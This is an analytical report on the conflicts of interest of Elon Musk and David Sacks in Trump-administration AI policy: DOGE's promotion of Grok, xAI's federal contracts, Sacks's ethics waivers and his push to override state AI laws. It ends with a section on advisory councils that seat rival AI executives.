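Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025. Two weeks later, the White House confirmed that Musk was a special government employee, or SGE (Rogelberg, 2025, *White House confirms Elon Musk is a ‘special government employee’*). Musk had spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections.

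The administration gave two accounts of Musk's role. In February 2025, an official declared in a court filing that he was an adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions, while Trump described him that same month as the leader of DOGE. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later counted him among DOGE's four leaders, although he held no position in the DOGE office itself (GAO's *DOGE* (2026)). An advisory role would not have exempted Musk from section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which also covers advice. But it makes his influence harder to trace, because someone else always signed the decision.

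Trump announced Musk's departure at a press conference on May 30, 2025, and *Difficulties Documenting DOGE* (2026) reports no known formal document recording it. Unless Musk worked most weekends, he could probably have stayed longer under the 130-day limit for special government employees. Only days worked count toward that limit, and although May 30 was the administration's 131st day, the period had just 95 weekdays. Musk had also told investors that he would cut his DOGE work to a day or two a week from May.

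### Disclosure and recusal

Musk took no salary. A White House official said in February 2025 that Musk would file a confidential financial report and had received ethics training that week, according to a New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Richard Painter, who was chief ethics lawyer to President George W. Bush, called the arrangement a loophole. He told Axios that Musk's functions went far beyond those of any special government employee he had heard of (*Musk adds "special government employee" to resume*, 2025).

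The public already knew roughly what Musk owned. CBS News cited estimates that his Tesla stake was worth $158 billion and his SpaceX stake $136 billion. A published report would have been more useful for showing his debts and smaller private investments.

The White House relied on Musk to identify his own conflicts of interest. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on February 3 that if he found a conflict with the contracts and funding DOGE was overseeing, "then Elon will excuse himself from those contracts". In March the White House said he had committed to recusing himself, but NBC Los Angeles' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk* (2025) reported no evidence of an ethics waiver. In late April, Democratic staff on a Senate investigations panel found no sign that he had recused himself from any matter or sold any assets.

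Section 208 puts the first duty to step aside on the employee, so it was proper to expect Musk to recuse himself, but outsiders could not check whether he did. An ethics office can give an adviser a written list of companies and subjects to avoid, and have an assistant screen the adviser's meetings and papers against it. The White House published no such list for Musk. His companies dealt with so many agencies that a complete list would have ruled out much of DOGE's work.

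The audit published in August 2026 covered only part of this. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) told GAO that, after questions from Congress, it had asked the White House in March and April 2025 about possible ethics issues involving Musk. The White House ethics official replied that the office had improved its process. OGE, whose director Trump had dismissed in February, considered the answer sufficient and closed the matter.

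OGE also told GAO that it had received no waivers requiring its review from the White House Office or the DOGE office. This does not rule out a waiver for Musk, because the White House gave Sacks waivers in the same period.

GAO asked the White House for the training records and financial disclosures of DOGE personnel but never received them. Ten agencies also failed to provide the records GAO wanted, as Defense One (2026) reported. Auditors therefore could not confirm the official's February 2025 statement that Musk had completed his training and would file a report. Missing records do not prove a violation, and oversight was weak before DOGE. OGE officials said several earlier administrations had also declined to let them review White House ethics programmes.

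### Grok inside agencies

Most of the evidence that DOGE used Musk's Grok comes from unnamed sources. Reuters spoke to three of them for a May 2025 story, which InnovationAus republished as *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. One said DOGE staff were using a customised version of Grok to query government data and prepare reports. The other two said DOGE staff had spent two months telling officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok, which the department had not approved. Under President Biden, the department had approved OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for non-sensitive work.

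A Homeland Security spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed any employees to use particular products. Musk, xAI and the White House did not respond to Reuters. The reporters could not find out which data DOGE had put into Grok, whether the government would have paid for it, or whether Homeland Security staff had done as they were told. In May the department cut off all commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, because it suspected that employees had misused them with sensitive data, so any attempt by DOGE to win the department as a customer for xAI had little visible success.

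A letter published by Representative Beyer's office raises a separate allegation, citing a report that a DOGE staff member who was still employed at SpaceX had built an assistant for colleagues on Grok-2, an older xAI model, and hosted it on a personal website. The choice of model may have an innocent explanation, since people from Musk's companies would know Grok best. It would still have given xAI an advantage over OpenAI and Google, whose employees weren't choosing tools for DOGE.

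Painter told Reuters that if Musk had taken part in decisions to use Grok, he might have broken section 208. He said that if staff had promoted it on their own to please Musk, nobody could prosecute, although the White House ought to have stopped them. The second possibility is at least as plausible as the first, because everyone at DOGE knew who owned Grok and could have promoted it without Musk mentioning it.

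### Government data

DOGE staff gained access to federal databases holding personal information on millions of Americans. Such access could help a model developer train its models, because government records contain text and figures that no rival can collect from the internet. The questions officials ask a chatbot would also show the developer what to build for them, and contract files could reveal a competitor's prices.

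Specialists in technology and ethics raised similar concerns with Reuters, which noted that xAI's website allowed the company to monitor Grok users for "specific business purposes". But Reuters did not establish that any federal data had reached xAI.

GAO's report includes a hypothetical example close to Musk's situation. A temporary official works for a company that competes for federal contracts and is being considered for an assignment with access to sensitive data about its competitors. If the agency decided that access alone would affect the official's financial interests, the official would need an exemption or a waiver to take the assignment while still working for the company. By that standard, the risk to xAI's competitors needed attention before anyone misused their data. The example applies less clearly to an adviser who never opened the databases himself but whose team did.

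Only one detailed audit has examined DOGE's access at an agency with cases against Musk's companies, and its finding was reassuring. The National Labor Relations Board had accused SpaceX and Tesla of treating workers illegally. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) found that DOGE staff assigned to the board did not enter its computer systems between April 16 and July 25, 2025. However, that period began almost three months after DOGE started, and the finding covers only one agency.

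### xAI's federal contracts

xAI's two main federal agreements came after Musk had left. On July 14, 2025, the company announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Less than a week earlier Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network.

The Forward's *Antisemitic memes fail to disqualify Elon Musk’s ‘MechaHitler’ bot* (2025) reported that the department also gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google awards of the same size. This suggests that the Pentagon didn't give xAI better terms, but including xAI at all could still have been a favour. Field, in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, described a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that xAI was a late addition. According to those reports, nobody had considered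 it for such a contract before March 2025, when Musk was in the White House.

The timing also has a technical explanation. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, its first model to compete closely with the best from OpenAI and Google. A Pentagon buyer with no interest in Musk's position might have started looking at xAI in March for that reason. Warren had herself urged the department in May to keep its AI contracting competitive (Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*), and adding a fourth supplier increases competition.

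The other agreement, with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has a more troubling history. The Independent, summarising a Wired investigation, reported that GSA leaders pressed their staff in June 2025 to bring in Grok. An employee recalled that when colleagues asked whether they were sure, they were told, "No, we gotta have Grok." GSA put xAI on its main list of approved suppliers before Grok's antisemitic posts appeared.

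In August GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not with xAI. The agency told FedScoop that all companies were still under consideration (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*). Wired later reported that xAI had been due to receive a similar deal, which fell through. In emails that Wired published at the end of the month, GSA's leadership told staff to put xAI back on the list and attributed the instruction to the White House (Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*). The emails are better evidence than the employees' recollections, but they don't show who in the White House made the request or why.

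GSA (2025) announced the agreement with xAI on September 25. Most of the prices below come from Fortune (2025).

| | Pentagon award in 2025 | Price to each agency under GSA's deal | GSA's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Up to $200 million | $1 | August |
| **Anthropic** | Up to $200 million | $1 | August |
| **Google** | Up to $200 million | 47 cents | August |
| **Meta** | Not among the four | Free | September |
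| **xAI** | Up to $200 million | 42 cents | September |

OpenAI charged each agency $1 for one year of access, while xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months, the longest term of any of these agreements. xAI would collect $168 if 400 agencies signed up. The agreement's commercial value lies in possible later sales, because agencies can upgrade to subscriptions with more features and higher security. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies install its models, which would give the company a presence inside those agencies.

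A low price that lasts longer benefits taxpayers as well as xAI. GSA said it kept the agreements short to stop one model from dominating and liked having the companies compete. Adding another supplier suits that aim, and xAI was the last to join. OpenAI, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) called xAI's "arch-rival", already had a deal. So the terms look ordinary, but GSA's decision to sign in September, after leaving Grok out in August, needs explaining.

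### Cuts to agencies that oversaw his companies

Musk's companies had more at stake in regulation than in selling chatbots. In November 2024 he wrote "Delete CFPB" about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which would oversee X's planned payment service. In February 2025, after DOGE staff had entered the bureau, he posted "CFPB RIP" with a gravestone. A union of bureau employees alleged in court that he had been closely involved in dismantling it. His posts strongly suggest that he wanted the bureau gone, but many Republicans had wanted the same for more than a decade.

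Other decisions helped Musk without singling him out. In January 2025, an order from Trump ended most of the work of the Labor Department office that investigated discrimination by federal contractors. The order also ended a planned review of Tesla, along with reviews of companies with no connection to Musk. Trump fired 19 inspectors general that month, at least two of whom had open inquiries linked to Musk's companies.

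The Justice Department's decision on February 21 to permanently drop a case against SpaceX is harder to explain as general policy. The department, which had accused the company of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum, gave no public explanation. Still, an administration so opposed to immigration might have dropped such a case against any employer.

*Special Interests over the Public Interest* (2025), a report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists dozens of actions that benefited Musk or raised questions about his conflicts of interest, and states that not all of them were illegal. Few of the actions related to xAI's models, and none of the agencies above tested frontier models for dangerous abilities.

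### The Senate estimate

The best-known figure in the case is $2.37 billion, from *Calculating Risk* (2025), a memo by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff counted 65 actual or potential federal actions against Musk and his companies as of January 20, 2025, and were able to put a value on 40 of them. The total is an estimate of the most the companies could have owed, in most cases if they had lost everything, though news stories often treated it as money Musk had saved or might save.

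Five items account for about 90 percent of the total:

| Matter | How the staff calculated it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Tesla's claims about self-driving** | Twice its 2024 revenue from the software | $1,192 million |
| **Racial harassment at a Tesla factory** | $300,000 for each of 1,540 Black workers | $462 million |
| **Neuralink's statements to investors** | All the money it raised in 2023, plus one penalty | $281 million |
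| **Musk's late disclosure of Twitter shares** | His alleged gain, plus one penalty | $150 million |
| **SpaceX's hiring** | $4,610 for each of 10,000 people hired | $46 million |

Half of the total comes from an investigation of Tesla in which the Justice Department had not brought charges. The law allows a fine of twice the gain from a fraud, so the staff doubled one year's revenue, treating all of it as the result of false claims. For SpaceX, they assumed each of 10,000 hirings was a separate violation.

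The staff said they had not considered how likely the government was to win, which greatly affects the result. If each case had a 10 percent chance of ending in the maximum penalty and otherwise cost nothing, the expected liability would be $237 million.

They also argued that the total was conservative because it omitted 25 matters they could not value, legal fees, and the cost of changing how the companies operate. That is a fair point about the omitted matters, but it doesn't make the figures for the included ones any more realistic.

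Only one of the five items in the table, the SpaceX case, had been dismissed when the staff published the memo in April 2025, and it made up 2 percent of the total. Warren's office wrote in June that many of the actions had since stalled or ended, but investigations often stall for years under any president. A better test would compare how often agencies dropped cases against Musk's companies with how often they dropped cases against similar companies whose owners had no White House role.

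### The four questions

Musk clearly stood to gain from xAI's sales to the government and from any harm that federal decisions might do to OpenAI, and he had much larger sums at stake in SpaceX and Tesla.

There is strong evidence that Musk took part in DOGE's work as a whole, but only weak evidence that he took part in its work on AI. No public document shows him asking an agency to use Grok or steering a contract to xAI. He had left office by the time both agreements were signed, and he appears in GSA's announcement only as the seller, thanking Trump. The most direct allegation about AI from his time in office concerns his reported attempt to change a data centre deal in the United Arab Emirates.

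Federal purchasing moved in favour of both xAI and its rivals. Every agency could get ChatGPT for a dollar, which someone using public office to hurt OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted. Safety policy is even harder to connect to Musk's stake in xAI. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. Also in 2024, Musk publicly supported a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on large developers, including xAI. His disputed call about federal testing rules came in May 2026, when he no longer held a government post.

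The Pentagon might well have bought Grok even if Musk had never worked in government, since it was buying from the other leading American developers and xAI had just caught up with them technically. It is less clear that the GSA would have, because the agency had gone ahead without xAI until its leaders cited the White House. But Musk's former post is only one possible reason for the GSA agreement. Trump had signed an order in July against "woke" AI in government, and xAI marketed Grok as the alternative. Trump may also have wanted to keep the goodwill of Musk, his largest donor, with whom he had quarrelled publicly in June. That would also be favouritism, but it would come from Musk's donations rather than his months as an adviser, so no recusal rule for temporary officials would have prevented it.

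## David Sacks as White House AI adviser

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025, received two ethics waivers that the White House published, whereas there is almost no public paperwork on Elon Musk's conflicts of interest. The waivers show how the government used the main exception to the conflict-of-interest law for someone with a large stake in AI.

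Trump announced the appointment in December 2024 and said that Sacks would also lead PCAST. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley and close to Vice President-elect JD Vance. Sacks served unpaid as a special government employee, which let him remain a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the role had shrunk because he did not want to give up Craft or become a full-time official.

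### How an investor's stake differs

A chief executive usually has most of their fortune in one company, while a venture investor may own parts of several competitors. Suppose an investor owns 5 percent of each of two rival developers. If a government contract shifts $1 billion in value from one to the other, the investor gains nothing overall, but an executive who owns 5 percent of the winner gains $50 million. If looser regulation instead adds $1 billion to the value of each company, the investor gains $100 million and the executive gains $50 million.

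An investor like Sacks has less reason than an executive to favour one company but more reason to favour the whole industry, and rivalry does least to correct the second bias.

Craft mainly backs young software companies, many of which build products on other companies' models. These startups benefit when models are cheap and when developers give some away, so their interests sometimes conflict with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. They also benefit from light rules on how businesses use AI. Sacks therefore had a financial interest in deregulation and open-weight models, whichever developer did best.

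### What Sacks sold

Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency and related investments, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. The best-known holdings were Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood (Weiss, 2025). Sacks also sold shares in private cryptocurrency companies and stakes in specialist funds. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), he had begun to sell his interests in about 90 other venture funds in case they later invested in cryptocurrency.

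Sacks's AI sales included his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. Axios (2025) said the sales covered developers of the underlying models and the largest cloud companies. They removed some of his most direct reasons to favour particular competitors, including Musk's xAI. He kept stakes in many smaller companies that use AI, and his spokeswoman said the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) had decided he should sell some types of AI investment but not others.

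### What the two waivers allowed

White House counsel David Warrington signed the cryptocurrency waiver on March 5, 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the waiver's central sentence, which waives any conflict "regarding particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Sacks could therefore help write a rule for all cryptocurrency companies. The waiver did not let him work on a contract with a company he partly owned, or on an enforcement case against it.

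The White House posted the AI waiver on June 13, 2025. The journalist Connie Loizos dated it to June in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, but the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reported that Sacks received both waivers in March. If the Times is right, he could have worked on AI policy under the waiver for more than two months before the public could read it.

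| | Cryptocurrency waiver | AI waiver |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 11 pages | 39 pages |
| **Main sales** | Bitcoin, Coinbase, Robinhood, private companies and specialist funds | Amazon, Meta and xAI |
| **What he kept** | Private companies worth under 3.8 percent of his investment assets, and some funds that might hold cryptocurrency | A minority of his earlier AI assets, according to the White House |
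| **Reason for allowing it** | Too small a part of his assets to be likely to affect his integrity | The same |

Both waivers relied on section 208(b)(1), the stricter of the two tests. Warren noted that the White House had acknowledged Sacks could influence the value of his own cryptocurrency investments. The White House argued that those investments were too small a part of his wealth to matter.

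### How a small percentage becomes a large sum

In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025) put Sacks's fortune at an estimated $2 billion. If all of it counted as investment assets, 3.8 percent would be $76 million. He would gain $7.6 million from a policy that raised the value of those holdings by 10 percent.

The $76 million figure is only a rough ceiling, because the waiver put the share below 3.8 percent and Sacks may own assets other than investments. Even so, it is about 1,500 times the $50,000 exemption for publicly traded stock in companies affected by a general rule.

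The percentage could also understate how much Sacks stood to gain. Partners who run a venture fund usually receive about a fifth of the profits they make for other investors, on top of the return on their own money. Suppose a fund invests $500 million in AI start-ups, including $10 million of the partners' own money, and the investments double in value. The partners make $10 million on their own money and about $98 million from their share of the other investors' profit. A calculation based only on the partners' own money would miss most of their stake.

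The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks had directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It did not measure the investments' value. Sacks's filings classed 438 of his investments as software or hardware companies, although the companies advertised AI services, called themselves AI businesses or had AI in their names.

The count and the waiver are consistent because someone can sell a few very large holdings, which make up most of the value, and keep hundreds of small ones. Nearly every software start-up was also advertising AI by 2025, so the newspaper's category includes companies that AI policy would barely affect. Counting them all as AI companies makes Sacks's conflict look bigger. It also makes it less likely that he needed a waiver, because a policy on AI then starts to look like one for a large and diverse group, which section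 208 does not cover.

The public could not settle the question, because Sacks's financial disclosure report was confidential. In May 2025, Warren asked OGE to seek Sacks's consent to publish it. She and Representative Melanie Stansbury later proposed a bill that would have made the report public and required OGE to agree to any waiver.

### Clark's criticism and the replies

Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), she argued that White House lawyers had not done an objective analysis and aimed to let Sacks profit from his position. She compared the waivers to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Clark had earlier pointed out that the cryptocurrency waiver gave percentages of his assets but no dollar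 amounts.

Her point about dollar amounts is hard to answer. The White House could easily have published a range for each holding, which would have let outsiders judge whether the interest was substantial. The comparison with a pardon is less convincing, because every valid waiver permits something that would otherwise be a crime, and Congress created waivers for that purpose. The documents also don't establish Clark's claim about motive, since a White House that wanted Sacks's advice and thought his remaining holdings were harmless would have signed the same papers.

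Sacks replied on *All-In*, the podcast he continued to co-host while in government, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had cost him money. That is plausible, since he could not defer tax on the sales and anyone who sold xAI shares in early 2025 missed a large rise in their value. But he could have lost money on those sales and still stood to gain from the investments he kept.

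He also said that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. But according to the cryptocurrency waiver, the decision was the White House's to make after consulting OGE, and a waiver is needed only when there is a conflict. OGE may well have agreed with the outcome, but Warren could not tell whether it had supported the waiver, or even whether the White House had consulted it before Trump dismissed its director.

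The White House said that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and that his knowledge was valuable to Trump's technology agenda. Sam Altman, Musk and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, also defended him. All three ran companies that his advice could affect, so their support is better evidence of his popularity in the industry than of his impartiality.

Shontell made a better case for him, arguing that someone with a $2 billion fortune was unlikely to have gone to Washington mainly for money, and that competent advice on AI was well worth some private benefit. She also called for "radical transparency" from anyone close to the president. Sacks told her that think-tank experts understood little about how the technology industry works or how much damage their ideas could do. His experience as a founder and investor supports that argument, but publishing his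 holdings would not have made that experience less useful to the government.

### The 130 days

Before he started, Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of the weekdays in a year is about 130 days, which is the limit for a special government employee. His Washington days alone would have reached that limit, and any government work on a Silicon Valley day, even an hour-long call about a draft order, would have counted as another full day.

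According to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Sacks would have reached the limit on May 29, 2025 if he had worked every calendar day, or on July 25 if he had worked every business day. Neither assumption matches the schedule he had described, so the lawmakers' letter raised a fair question without showing a violation.

Sacks announced on March 26, 2026 that he had "used up that time" and was no longer a special government employee, according to *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), which reproduces the start of a report from The Verge. An administration official confirmed that he had left the post and had not served his 130 days consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). About 309 weekdays had passed since the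 inauguration, so 130 days of work would have averaged just over two days a week.

His explanation does not fully account for his departure, because the limit is not a lifetime total and the White House could have made a new estimate in January 2026 and kept him on. He may have expected to exceed 130 days again, or the White House may have wanted to end the argument. Only a record of the days he worked could show whether he had stayed within the limit.

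### His status since March 2026

News reports differed on how Sacks's role had changed. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* presented the PCAST appointment as an expansion of his role, and Taylor still called him the AI and crypto czar on the day Sacks said he had left. But the White House did announce on March 25 that he would co-chair the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.

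His legal status is less clear. Trump's January 2025 order creating PCAST (Federal Register, 2025) reserves the two co-chair positions for the president's science adviser and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post Sacks had just given up. The Federal Register listed no amendment to the order by August 2026, and the council's page (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026) still cited the original order in late October.

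Trump appears to have kept Sacks as co-chair from outside government, regardless of the order's wording. Presidents have wide discretion over their own advisory bodies, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. If Sacks's role is to give independent judgment, he is probably a special government employee again, under a new appointment. The White House may instead treat him as a representative of the technology industry. The order describes outside members as "distinguished individuals and representatives", which fits either status, and neither the order nor the March announcement settles which one he holds.

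Whether Sacks is a special government employee or a representative matters if PCAST considers a rule for AI companies. A representative would not need a waiver, but if Sacks is a special government employee, he would probably need a new one for his new role. He could get it under section 208(b)(3), which sets an easier test for members of advisory committees.

### Influence without the post

Sacks remained prominent after losing the title. In June 2026 he argued on Fox Business that the United States led China in AI by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him Trump's top adviser on AI and quoted him saying that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic".

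Television interviews are weak evidence of Sacks's influence on the president compared with his reported calls about the testing order in May 2026 and his role in chip exports while he was still in the White House.

Trump's statements remained close to Sacks's. When Trump promised a new AI adviser in September 2026, he wrote that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with harmful uses of AI. *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026) noted that Sacks had called that week for developers to be responsible for the safety of their products, and that he shared Trump's scepticism about new regulation. The similarity may reflect agreement rather than Sacks's influence. In October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings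 with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). Choosing an intelligence official rather than another investor suggests that security had become a larger concern, whatever Sacks was advising.

### The effort to override state AI laws

By December 2025 states had passed more than 100 laws on AI. Most dealt with deepfakes or required companies to disclose more about their models. A few went further, such as Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions like hiring and lending.

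House Republicans voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

Trump then acted on his own, with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law to override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order's effect depended on judges, the threat to funding and eventually Congress.

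There is little doubt that Sacks took part. Michigan Public reported that he had helped shape the order and that the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he advocated it. The order also named his post and assigned it work. In March 2026, he promoted the administration's legislative proposal in the same interview in which he disclosed his departure.

Many companies stood to gain from the measure, and OpenAI, Google and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm and later joined PCAST, argued that fifty sets of rules would kill start-ups. His argument has some merit because fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, including many in Craft's portfolio. But the benefit to a typical small company was probably modest, since a law on deepfakes, for example, would have little effect on a start-up that sells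 accounting software.

The public could also gain if one good national law replaced many confusing state laws. But the order began challenging state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement, which suited companies that wanted less regulation more than those that only wanted consistent rules.

Party politics explains part of the policy. Trump had promised to deregulate AI before Sacks took office, and in his order he criticised Colorado's law in particular, arguing that it could push AI systems to give false answers to avoid unequal results. Democratic-run states passed many of the most ambitious state laws. Yet nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the ten-year ban, and Republican states such as Texas and Utah had AI laws of their own. The dispute was largely between two groups of Trump's supporters, one close to the technology industry and the other suspicious of it.

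Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, spoke for the second group. He told NPR that he objected mainly to Sacks's "judgment" rather than his conflicts of interest, and that Sacks cared about the industry's dominance and had no regard for public safety. Bannon gave more weight to Sacks's beliefs, which is notable because he had good reason to use the financial argument against an opponent.

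### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that some fear of advanced AI was appropriate. Sacks replied on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly to blame for a rush of state regulation that was harming start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported California's new safety law, SB 53, because Congress had not produced one. The law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

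The revenue threshold is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a developer that wanted to burden small competitors would have opposed it. Amodei's description was slightly too generous. SB 53 puts some lighter duties on smaller companies that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power, though very few start-ups do.

Sacks's claim about responsibility is also doubtful. Most state laws concerned deepfakes and disclosure, not the catastrophic risks that Anthropic emphasises, and California legislators had been working on frontier safety before the company endorsed SB 53. A narrower version of his charge is more plausible. SB 53 requires large competitors such as Meta and xAI to publish the kind of safety plans Anthropic already had, so Anthropic has to change less to comply than they do. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the law, but it does not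 mean that the law is bad for the public or that the company's fears are insincere.

Sacks's firm owned stakes in the start-ups he said he was defending, so if a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument about regulation, it would discredit his as well as Anthropic's.

### Did the stake change the policy?

Sacks had a stake of unknown dollar value, and his part in the override is far better documented than Musk's in federal purchases of Grok. Federal policy also moved in a direction that favoured his investments, at least within the executive branch. He did not get everything he wanted, because Congress rejected the idea of an override twice in 2025 and was still working on drafts in 2026.

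The White House had shelved the idea for the order more than once while Sacks kept pressing for it, which suggests that his persistence changed the policy. His investments distorted the policy only if he would have given different advice, or pressed it less hard, without them.

Several facts suggest he would have said much the same. House Republicans had already voted for a stronger version, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute had proposed a pause on AI regulation in 2024. Sacks did not soften his position after selling his holdings in Meta, Amazon and xAI, as someone guided mainly by them might have done. But he still had his place at Craft, so the sales are only a partial test. If he had recused himself, Kratsios, who also favoured light regulation, would still have been there, and Andreessen and OpenAI would still have been lobbying.

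A federal rescue of failing AI companies would be a more revealing test, because it would help investors at taxpayers' expense and contradict the free-market case against regulation. Sacks called loudly for the government to step in when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. In November 2025 he went against his financial interest and wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", but within weeks he warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Bannon and Clark both feared that investors would ask for public money if the boom ended.

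## Advisory councils that seat competing AI executives

In March 2026 David Sacks went from advising the president individually to co-chairing PCAST, a council that includes competing companies. Economic theory suggests that competitors can correct one another's advice if they want opposite things and officials hear from both. Governments had already seated rival AI companies together on two other US bodies and one at the United Nations (UN).

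| | National Security Commission on AI | Homeland Security's AI board | UN advisory body | PCAST under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | 2018–2021 | April 2024–January 2025 | 2023–2024 | Members since March 2026 |
| **Membership** | 15, including four executives from competing cloud companies | 22 at its launch, ten of them heads of technology companies | 39, including staff of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 13, nearly all technology executives or investors, plus two co-chairs |
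| **Members' status** | Federal employees, under the law that created it | Probably representatives of their organisations | Individuals, not representatives | Not public |
| **Financial disclosure** | Confidential | None published | None published | None published |
| **Meetings** | Closed until 2020, then partly open | Closed | Mostly closed, with outside consultations | None of the full council by early December 2026 |
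| **Output on AI** | Several reports | One voluntary framework | A report with seven recommendations | One report requested, none published |

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should use AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who led AI work at Google's cloud business. All four companies wanted to sell cloud computing to the government.

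The commission at first met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for its records in September 2019. The commission replied that the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies, did not apply to it. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that the act did apply. The commission then argued that, as an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee required to meet in public. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, and the commission began to hold open meetings. By then it had already sent Congress an interim report and a first set of detailed recommendations, both prepared in private.

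The lawsuit did not establish what the commissioners owned, but CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He made a few directly, and venture funds he helped finance made most of the others. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them all. The public already knew that Schmidt owned billions of dollars of shares in Google's parent company, but it could not have known about most of the smaller stakes.

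Those investments probably did not change Schmidt's advice much. In 2017, before the commission existed, he was already warning that China could overtake the United States in AI, and he wanted the government to spend more for that reason. His Google shares are harder to rule out as an influence because he had owned them for far longer.

The final report, in March 2021, called for federal spending on AI research outside defence to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. Congress adopted many of the commission's other proposals but not this one, which was the most expensive and would have helped universities as well as every company on the commission. Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to Sacks and his co-chair, Michael Kratsios, that actual spending over the past five years was $3.3 billion, about a tenth of what the commission had recommended. But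 $32 billion was the target for a single year, and doubling up to that level implies about $62 billion over five years. If $3.3 billion is a five-year total, Congress provided only about a twentieth of the recommended amount.

No company's commissioner published a dissent from the final report, even though their companies were fighting over a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract during the same years. Oracle went to court over a bidding process that it said favoured Amazon, and Amazon sued after Microsoft won. According to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), Catz was accused of using a private dinner with Trump to argue against an award to Amazon. The Pentagon eventually cancelled the contract. Catz and Jassy could agree on a national strategy while their companies opposed each other in court because the strategy didn't decide which company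 would get the contract.

Some of the advice suited all four companies. The commission supported a national research cloud, which would give academics computing power that the government would probably buy from such companies. Many academics wanted it too. The commission also urged tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. There was a good security argument for this, since China could not easily replace the machines, but the manufacturers that would lose sales were Dutch and Japanese and had no seat on the commission.

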